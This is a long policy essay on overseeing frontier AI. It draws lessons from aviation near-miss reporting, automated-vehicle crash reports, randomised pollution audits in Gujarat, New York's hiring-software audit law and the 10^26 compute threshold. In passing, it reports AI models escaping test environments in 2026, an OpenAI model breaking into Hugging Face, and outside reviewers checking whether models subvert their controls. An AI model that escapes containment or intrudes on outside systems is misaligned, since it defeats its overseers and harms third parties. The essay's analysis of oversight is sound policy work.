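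Collecting many reports also doesn't help if nobody looks for patterns in them. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 times a day. According to FlightGlobal, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said this data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time.

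The FAA had mostly reviewed such events one by one to see whether somebody had broken a rule, according to the Washington Examiner's account of the NTSB hearing. Staff feared retaliation, and managers often discouraged reports that would make their facility look bad. The NTSB included the FAA's failure to review the data and act on recommendations in the probable cause. The FAA had also received a warning and not acted on it before the TWA 514 crash fifty years earlier.

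### Compulsory crash reports for automated vehicles

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), chose compulsory reporting for vehicle automation, a technology much closer to AI. Since 2021, its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. For driver assistance systems, which need an attentive human driver, companies must report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. For vehicles that drive themselves, they must also report crashes that led to a tow or to property damage above a threshold.

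NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) loosened the reporting requirements, effective June 16, 2025. Reports on the most severe crashes are now due within five days and the others monthly, and companies need not file updates when they have nothing new to report. The law firm Sidley noted that some had expected the government to repeal the order.

In a May 2026 notice, NHTSA called the crash reports a primary source of information on potential defects. The agency can then investigate and require a company to fix its vehicles or take them off the road. The order also lets the agency punish companies that conceal information. In 2024 the driverless taxi company Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty after omitting from its reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. This evidence doesn't show how many crashes the order has prevented, but the order has given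 the regulator information that it previously received late and inconsistently.

The reports are poor statistics. Companies do not have to say how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. A manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit data learns of more crashes, and therefore reports more, than one that waits for customers to complain. Some crashes appear twice, and first reports may be incomplete or wrong. Totals from before and after the 2025 amendment are not comparable because it changed which crashes count.

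Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. An outside engineer trying to learn from the crash would want those items most.

### Would it work for AI?

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a system for reporting adverse events and described the Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example of confidential reporting. The state laws that followed look more like accident notification, since they mostly require a report only after harm has occurred.

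*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries treat near misses as a normal part of detecting danger. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists several places that accept reports about AI, but they serve other purposes. For example, the AI Incident Database collects cases that have appeared in the news, and Mozilla's 0DIN passes security flaws to the company affected. Neither is likely to receive a report of a model that almost escaped from a test inside a laboratory.

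Such a channel would be for events like the 2026 escapes from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies had encountered much the same hazard, as United and TWA had, and other developers presumably run similar tests.

Copying ASRS would be difficult, however, because its bargain depends on the FAA's power over individual pilots. Pilots report partly to protect a certificate that the FAA could suspend. AI engineers hold no government licence, so the government has no comparable penalty to waive. It could waive a company's fine, but state fines are small, and developers probably worry more about lawsuits, bad publicity and losing customers. Engineers who report without permission worry about being fired. An AI version would therefore need legal limits on how courts and employers can use reports, which is a much bigger concession than waiving a fine.

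*Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting under the EU's AI Act from liability and to create independent investigators. It warns that when the same body plays several roles, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. In Illinois, incident reports go to the attorney general, who also enforces the state's act, which is roughly the arrangement the FAA decided against in 1975. This may be acceptable for disasters, which are hard to conceal, but it would be bad for near misses.

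Removing names would also protect AI companies less than it protects flight crews. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft into the same airports, so a report about a confusing chart could come from almost any of them and is useful to everyone who uses the chart. There are so few frontier AI developers that any description detailed enough to be useful might identify the company, and might reveal trade secrets about how it trains or tests its models. The flaw might also be specific to that company's methods, which would make the report less useful to others. But a body that received these reports would have so few companies to warn that it could speak to each of them privately, without a public database.

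Some AI findings should not be public, because a report explaining how someone got past a model's safeguards also shows others how to do it. A report about a badly marked taxiway carries no such risk and makes the pilots who read it safer. AI alerts would have to go first to the companies able to fix the problem, as reports of software vulnerabilities often do, and be published later or not at all. Researchers outside the industry would then learn much less from them than they do from ASRS.

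Researchers disagree over whether reporting AI near misses should be voluntary. Sidhu and colleagues note that Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, favour compulsory reporting of near misses as well as incidents, but that a wide duty could burden companies and the officials who read the reports. ASRS handles about 400 reports each working day with a staff of veteran pilots, controllers and mechanics. People with equivalent experience in AI mostly work for the developers.

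The aviation argument against compulsion is weaker for AI in one respect, because an AI system's actions usually leave logs that an inspector could compare with the company's report, while the evidence of the United crew's mistake was mainly their own memory. Logs don't reveal every incident, though. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. A sensible rule might require companies to report serious near misses that their own monitoring has flagged, and offer ASRS-style protection to employees who report the rest.

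## Independent audits of Gujarat factories and New York hiring software

Incident reports come from people inside an organisation, whereas audits are done by outsiders. The organisation usually chooses and pays its auditor, as large AI developers will in Illinois from 2028, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India, where four economists changed who chose and paid the auditors and then measured the factories' air and water pollution.

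### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat contains India's two most polluted industrial clusters. In 1996, when government inspections seemed to be failing, its High Court required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. A certified firm visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and filed a report. The plant hired and paid the auditor, but the court included safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

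*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit results were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out, but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

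Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, put 233 of them under new rules at random for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not dismiss it;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit;
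- engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, pay depended on accuracy, so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year the colleges also remeasured a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions. The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and only 7% above it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors were evidently making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. They also missed some very clean plants, perhaps because it was cheaper to make up a narrow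 pass than to take a real measurement. Across all pollutants, they falsely passed about 29% of readings.

Under the new rules, false passes fell by about 80%, though auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, where the colleges found 14%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules gave them a reason to. That makes it hard to attribute the improvement to better auditors joining the experiment.

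A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit is 30.) Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is because plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where the reading was over ten times the limit.

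The finding on pollution is less secure than the finding on honesty. It depends a good deal on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. They give reasons for thinking those readings were genuine, including the plants' long records of violations.

### Which part of the package worked

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. The experiment therefore cannot show whether randomly assigning auditors would have worked without central payment, or whether rechecks would have worked without either.

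There is some evidence about the other parts, though none of it comes from random assignment. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy at the start of the second year, the pollution they reported at these plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no such jump under the old rules. True pollution there was probably falling at the time, so the jump seems to reflect more honest reporting, though something else could have changed that January. After the colleges extended surprise rechecks to plants under the old rules, auditors who had just been rechecked reported more accurately at those plants. Duflo and colleagues call this second piece of evidence tentative.

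They also argue that the parts of the package depend on each other. If nobody rechecks the work, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants still choose their auditors, those known to be lenient get more work even with some rechecking. A randomly assigned auditor who is paid less than measuring costs will not measure. This economic reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, so the Gujarat results don't directly support a legislature's decision to adopt only one part.

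The researchers roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though their costs are incomplete and their figure for the harm done by pollution may not fit the setting. The study also covered only two years, and they warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### Government inspectors in California

A government can also send its own inspectors. California picks some workplaces at random for safety inspections, which allowed Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) to run something close to a clinical trial. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs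 (the cost of insurance claims by injured staff). The study found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or whether the firm stayed in business, though with about 800 workplaces it could have missed a small effect.

The study compared inspection with no inspection, so it doesn't show that government inspectors do better than private auditors. Gujarat's court turned to private auditors because inspections there had disappointed. But firms could not choose the California inspectors or the auditors under Gujarat's new rules, and neither group's income depended on pleasing the firms. Both sets of results suggest that outside checks can change what happens in factories, at least where a regulator has the power to punish.

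### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has the closest thing to a working AI audit law. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021 amid worries about software that scores job applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an interview app that gave a reporter 6 out of 9 for English when she had answered every question in German. Since July 5, 2023, employers that use an automated tool in hiring or promotion have had to tell applicants about it, hire an independent auditor each year to test it for race and sex bias, and post the results. As *Auditing Work* (2024) explains, the employer chooses and hires the auditor, so the law has the same basic structure as Gujarat's old system.

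The test only compares how often the software favours applicants from different groups. The app that mistook German for English could therefore pass if it was equally inaccurate for every group.

For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites and job listings of 391 employers a few months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports, posted by fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

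Nobody can tell whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, and the city's final rule defines those words narrowly. The tool's score must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor, or overrule a person's conclusion. Each employer decides whether its own software meets that test and need not tell anyone what it decided. Suppose an employer uses software to rank 2,000 applicants and its recruiters read the top 100. It can say that the recruiters make the decision, and post nothing. An employer that lets the software decide and ignores the law also posts nothing, as does one that uses no software. An applicant, researcher or city official can't tell the three apart from their websites, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

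The reports that do appear are hard to interpret for the same reason. Nearly all of those in the study showed every group selected at more than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group, a common threshold for spotting discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with embarrassing results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. Gujarat had a similar problem. About 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no audit in a given year, usually claiming that they were exempt, and there were signs that the dirtiest plants were among them. The new rules made auditors more honest but did not get more plants to file. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 public reports under the New York law, covering 116 audits.

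The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have asked the silent employers to explain themselves, but it mostly waited for complaints. That was unlikely to work, because applicants who get no notice don't know that software was involved. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had looked at 32 companies and found one apparent problem, while the state's auditors found 17 potential violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The hiring-software vendor Bryq writes in *NYC Local Law 144* that the department identified no violations in those two years, so it presumably never confirmed the one it suspected.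 Fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day are a weak deterrent when the department finds so few violations.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In another audit in August 2026, the state examined the city government's own AI tools and criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report them, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest yearly list included a record number of tools.

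The frontier AI laws leave developers less room to decide for themselves whether they are covered, because coverage depends on figures. But when a developer files no incident reports, it is unclear whether it had no incidents or decided that what happened was not on the list. Lawmakers could easily fix this by requiring signed statements, since a false statement is much easier to punish than a failure to file. An employer would declare that it uses no covered tool and say why, and a developer would declare that it had no reportable incident and describe the events it had ruled out.

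### Who chooses, pays and edits the AI auditors

Frontier AI companies have begun to let in outside evaluators before any law requires it. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Both companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they agreed to outside assessment. The table compares the results with Gujarat's reform and the Illinois law.

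| | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois, from 2028 | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | A lottery | The developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | A central fund | The developer, though the fee cannot depend on the result | METR itself; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Unclear |
| Who rechecks the work | Engineering colleges | Nobody | No formal recheck | No formal recheck |
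| Who can cut the report | Nobody; the regulator gets all of it | The developer, including in the state's copy | Anthropic, in set categories | OpenAI, for confidential information |

Under the Illinois ban on financial ties, a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. That possibility made it profitable for auditors in Gujarat to be lenient.

Anthropic's arrangement with the nonprofit evaluator METR involves no fee. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR company computers, office space and roughly the access its own risk assessors have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say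 publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, has less freedom because it needs the company's approval to publish. A few days before the METR announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could say.

METR published its first assessment under the arrangement on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of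 the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers could not check much of the support for this conclusion.

The access revealed a difference that an auditor with only the public report could not have seen. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the confidential version of the same report put the central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The figure resembles the Gujarat readings just below the limit, but it is only one number, and Anthropic gave METR the document that revealed the difference.

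METR took no money from Anthropic, but it could still lose its access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence, including holding no equity in the company, among the things an evaluator needs, but the company still decides which evaluators to admit. For an organisation that exists to study frontier models, exclusion from a leading laboratory could do more harm than a lost contract. There is no sign that METR softened anything for this reason. However, there was presumably no sign that some Gujarat auditors had softened their findings until someone rechecked them, which is a reason to have evaluators' work rechecked as well.

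OpenAI's version, announced on November 16, 2026, is looser in some ways and tighter in others. Four organisations have separate agreements:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, looking at whether models try to subvert the controls on them;
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward);
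- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's own alignment tests;
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The last of these sounds more like consulting than auditing, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may see some unreleased models, source code and training data. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

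The main complaint is that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Even so, an engineer worried about a model would have to raise it with the auditor with their employer's knowledge,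 and aviation's reporting system exists because people in that position tend to say nothing.

Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the limits on its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls an essential part of the deal. That right does not give Apollo more access, but it stops anyone from presenting a narrow review as a broad one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but judges that it falls short of what the company's chief executive promised.

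Neither company's arrangement requires officials to act on a bad report. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were those with the most to fear from the regulator. Publicity may put some of the same pressure on AI companies, which care about their reputations, but nobody has tested how much.

### Too few auditors

Random assignment needs a pool of auditors, and frontier AI barely has one. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and more volunteered than the researchers could use. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model for loss of control, and several already have ties to the companies. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo has spent years working with OpenAI to test the company's alignment techniques. Random assignment among so few would often select an auditor with a conflict of interest or the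 one the developer would have picked anyway.

Those auditors are also understaffed. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, adding that large banks get teams of resident examiners. After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated, with six days on site. They had to give much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general says the intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court may not accept that number, but three people could not have properly investigated 80 incidents in six days.

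AI audits are also harder to recheck than factory audits. The engineering colleges in Gujarat took the same kind of sample from the same pipe with the same equipment, so a large gap meant somebody had probably lied. Two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a model deceives its developers. Gujarat paid its auditors for accuracy, but doing the same for AI auditors would require an agreed right answer, and often there isn't one. A second team could at least rerun some of the first team's tests to see whether the results match.

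Developers also reasonably worry about security, because every outsider with deep access is another way for secrets to leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Developers should be able to object, on stated grounds, to an auditor that cannot protect their secrets, but this is a much narrower right than choosing the auditor themselves.

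These objections weigh heavily against a lottery in the next year or two, but less against the rest of the package. A levy on developers could pay auditors from a common fund even if there were only three auditors. A state agency could receive the full report without the company's redactions, if it could keep the secrets. Auditors could serve terms of several years that the developer cannot end, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for settings where it takes a long time to learn a client's business. Anthropic's proposal to assign the best-rated evaluators at random goes a step further than its arrangement with METR.

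More auditors may also enter the field if the work pays enough. The Gujarat researchers attracted more auditors than they needed by offering a fee that covered the job, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Some US bills would license private verification bodies, which might bring in more. Until then, a small field has the advantage that each auditor has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in a concentrated market, but they note that in recent American experience a few famous firms dominated fields such as credit rating and, without close oversight, still failed to keep their reports reliable.

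## The 10^26 computing threshold and bank size thresholds

Audit and incident-reporting duties apply only to the companies a law covers. Under the American frontier AI laws, coverage depends on the 10^26 computing threshold. US lawmakers have used that number since 2023, and developers have since learned to build far more capable models with the same amount of computing.

### From the executive order to the FRONTIER Act

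The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the order contained two definitions. The broad one covered models that could seriously endanger security or public health, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The Commerce Department was to turn this definition into technical conditions and update them regularly. Until it did, a placeholder definition required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but by then California's legislators had borrowed the 10^26 number.

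The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. The performance test would have kept such models covered even after developers learned to train them with less computing. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million. This requirement could only narrow the bill's coverage, because a model now had to exceed both thresholds. It exempted no models above 10^26 operations in 2024, when training one cost more than $100 million anyway, but it would have exempted more of them as computing became cheaper. The final bill also let a state agency reset the operations threshold starting in 2027.

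When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same weakness. It keeps the 10^26 threshold, includes no performance test, and gives no agency the power to change the number. An early draft required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but CSIS notes that legislators dropped even that requirement. New York's RAISE bill at one point covered cheap models that learn from a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, probably because of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model. The final text does not mention them, and the lower threshold for biological models is also gone. The definitions became easier to apply with each revision but lost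 most of the provisions that would have kept them up to date.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, also starts from 10^26. The European Union's heaviest duties start at 10^25, and its basic documentation duties start at 10^23.

| Law or bill | Computing line | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | The Commerce Department |
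| SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | 10^26, if the computing cost over $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | The European Commission, which can also designate single models below the line |
| SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | The California legislature |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | 10^26 | The Energy Secretary proposes; Congress must approve |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | 10^26 | A Commerce Department official, who may raise it |

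### How to count training operations

A developer can estimate the count before training starts. Language models learn by predicting tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training text, each parameter, or weight, takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

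operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters on 1.67 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula counts only the parameters in use. If the same model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training would take about 10^25 operations.

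Anyone with the hardware records can also check the answer by multiplying the cluster's speed by its running time. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A cluster of 25,000 such chips performs 10^19 a second and takes 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, to reach 10^26.

These sums explain much of the number's appeal to legislators. A company knows roughly how much computing it is about to buy, so duties can begin before the model exists, when nobody yet knows what it will be able to do. The count is objective, and LawAI adds that it is hard to manipulate and tracks ability better than other simple measures, such as the number of parameters. The threshold also spares universities and small firms, which cannot afford such a large training run.

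However, only someone who can see the developer's records can easily check the count. Developers usually keep their figures secret for competitive reasons, and the transparency reports that the state laws require need not include them. A developer can also easily stay just under the threshold without falsifying its count. If the developer in the example trained on 1.6 × 10^13 tokens instead of 1.67 × 10^13, the total would fall to 9.6 × 10^25 and the model would be exempt, although it would be almost as capable.

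### Frontier models below the line

LawAI describes computing as a proxy for ability, which is a proxy for risk. By 2026 the link between computing and ability had weakened. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which estimates training computation from public information, counted three models above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU's heaviest duties apply but the American state laws do not.

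In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that some were well below the threshold and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's computing, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

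Anthropic remains a frontier developer under California's law if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. But the law's duties concern frontier models, so the company would not have to publish a transparency report for a record-setting model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, or report the theft of that model's weights, even if the theft caused a death. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but the law was meant to require them.

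McCandlish said Anthropic had regarded 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. He expected the 10^25 threshold in the company's federal proposal to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains models more efficiently. Anthropic advertises that efficiency in the announcement, but its recommendation is more credible because it would put more of the company's own models under regulation. He also said the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold. A lower threshold alone would not have made that incident reportable in California, because nobody was hurt.

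### How fast the number goes out of date

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. That means a developer needs only a sixth as much computing to reach the same ability a year later. The time it takes for the requirement to fall tenfold is the *t* for which 6^*t* = 10:

*t* = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

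Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. If the computing needed to match a given model falls tenfold about every 15 months, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model from that date with about 10^25 operations by the end of 2026 and 10^24 by spring 2028. These estimates are uncertain, and some efficiency improvements work better in large models than in small ones. If efficiency only triples each year, a tenfold fall takes about 25 months, roughly the time between the signing of the Illinois act and its first audit reports.

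A fixed threshold could still cover the newest models if the leading companies kept training with more and more computing, though it would miss older levels of ability as they required less computing to reach. Kaplan's disclosure weakens the case for the threshold because it shows that even the newest models do not reliably stay above it.

Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning, which follows the main stage of learning to predict text (pretraining), can add a great deal of ability. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, one of Epoch's three models above the line, scored 137. OpenAI's o3, which was worse at predicting text but had more training in reasoning, scored 149 and is not on Epoch's list. The test conditions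 differed, so small gaps may mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is wider than the ten-point range of the three Claude models. California's count includes reinforcement learning, but gives every operation the same weight, however much ability it adds. It also leaves out the computing that a finished model uses to think through an answer.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well they predict the next token (lower is better). On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. Under his proposal, companies would agree on perplexity limits and not pass one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity reflects improvements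 in pretraining methods. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not account for reinforcement learning. He warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which might create other safety problems. METR's figures also suggest that perplexity can improve faster than ability. It estimates that OpenAI's perplexity improved four to ten times faster in 2026 than in 2022–2025, without a matching acceleration in what the models could do.

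Testing models for dangerous abilities is a more direct solution, but it has its own difficulties. A simple count of computing operations is still useful for deciding which developers to watch before a model exists, provided that the rules can also cover models below the threshold.

### Too many models, or too few

The opposite complaint is that the threshold will soon cover too many companies. Analysts expect about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. By then, many of these models may be no more dangerous than free ones, but their developers would still have to complete the paperwork.

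This objection is weak against the state laws, which impose few requirements on developers with revenue below $500 million. It is fair against the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 and which has no revenue test. Anyone who trained a system using more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over code, data or model weights on request, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing.

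Both complaints about the 10^26 threshold can be true. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations and may use them to train mediocre models. As methods improve, the best developers can train a dangerous model with fewer operations. Raising the threshold would exempt more mediocre models but also more dangerous ones, and lowering it would cover more of both.

So it matters who can change the number, and in which direction. The European Commission has the most freedom. It can amend the 10^25 line, and it can designate a model below the line after considering factors such as its test results, training data and number of users. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Enacting one is about as hard as passing a new law, so the Secretary's power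 adds little beyond a formal way to request a change.

The FRONTIER Act's July version would let a new Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending by rule. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions no power to lower them. Presumably the sponsors wanted to stop a regulator from extending its own reach over small companies. Without that power, the official could raise the computing threshold in response to the complaint that it covers too many models, but could not lower it to cover a frontier model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The bill may still change. Trahan released a revised summary on November 19, but the full text had not followed by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

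LawAI observes that a definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court than one set by an agency, but an agency has more expertise and can act sooner. A statute can combine these advantages by fixing the general category and letting the agency set the numerical threshold within it.

### Covering companies instead of models

Several proposals set thresholds for the developer's revenue or spending, either alongside a computing threshold or in place of one. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a June 2026 draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have added a revenue test even for ordinary frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, has two upper tiers. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion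 and has spent at least $10 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act uses dollar amounts instead of a count of operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

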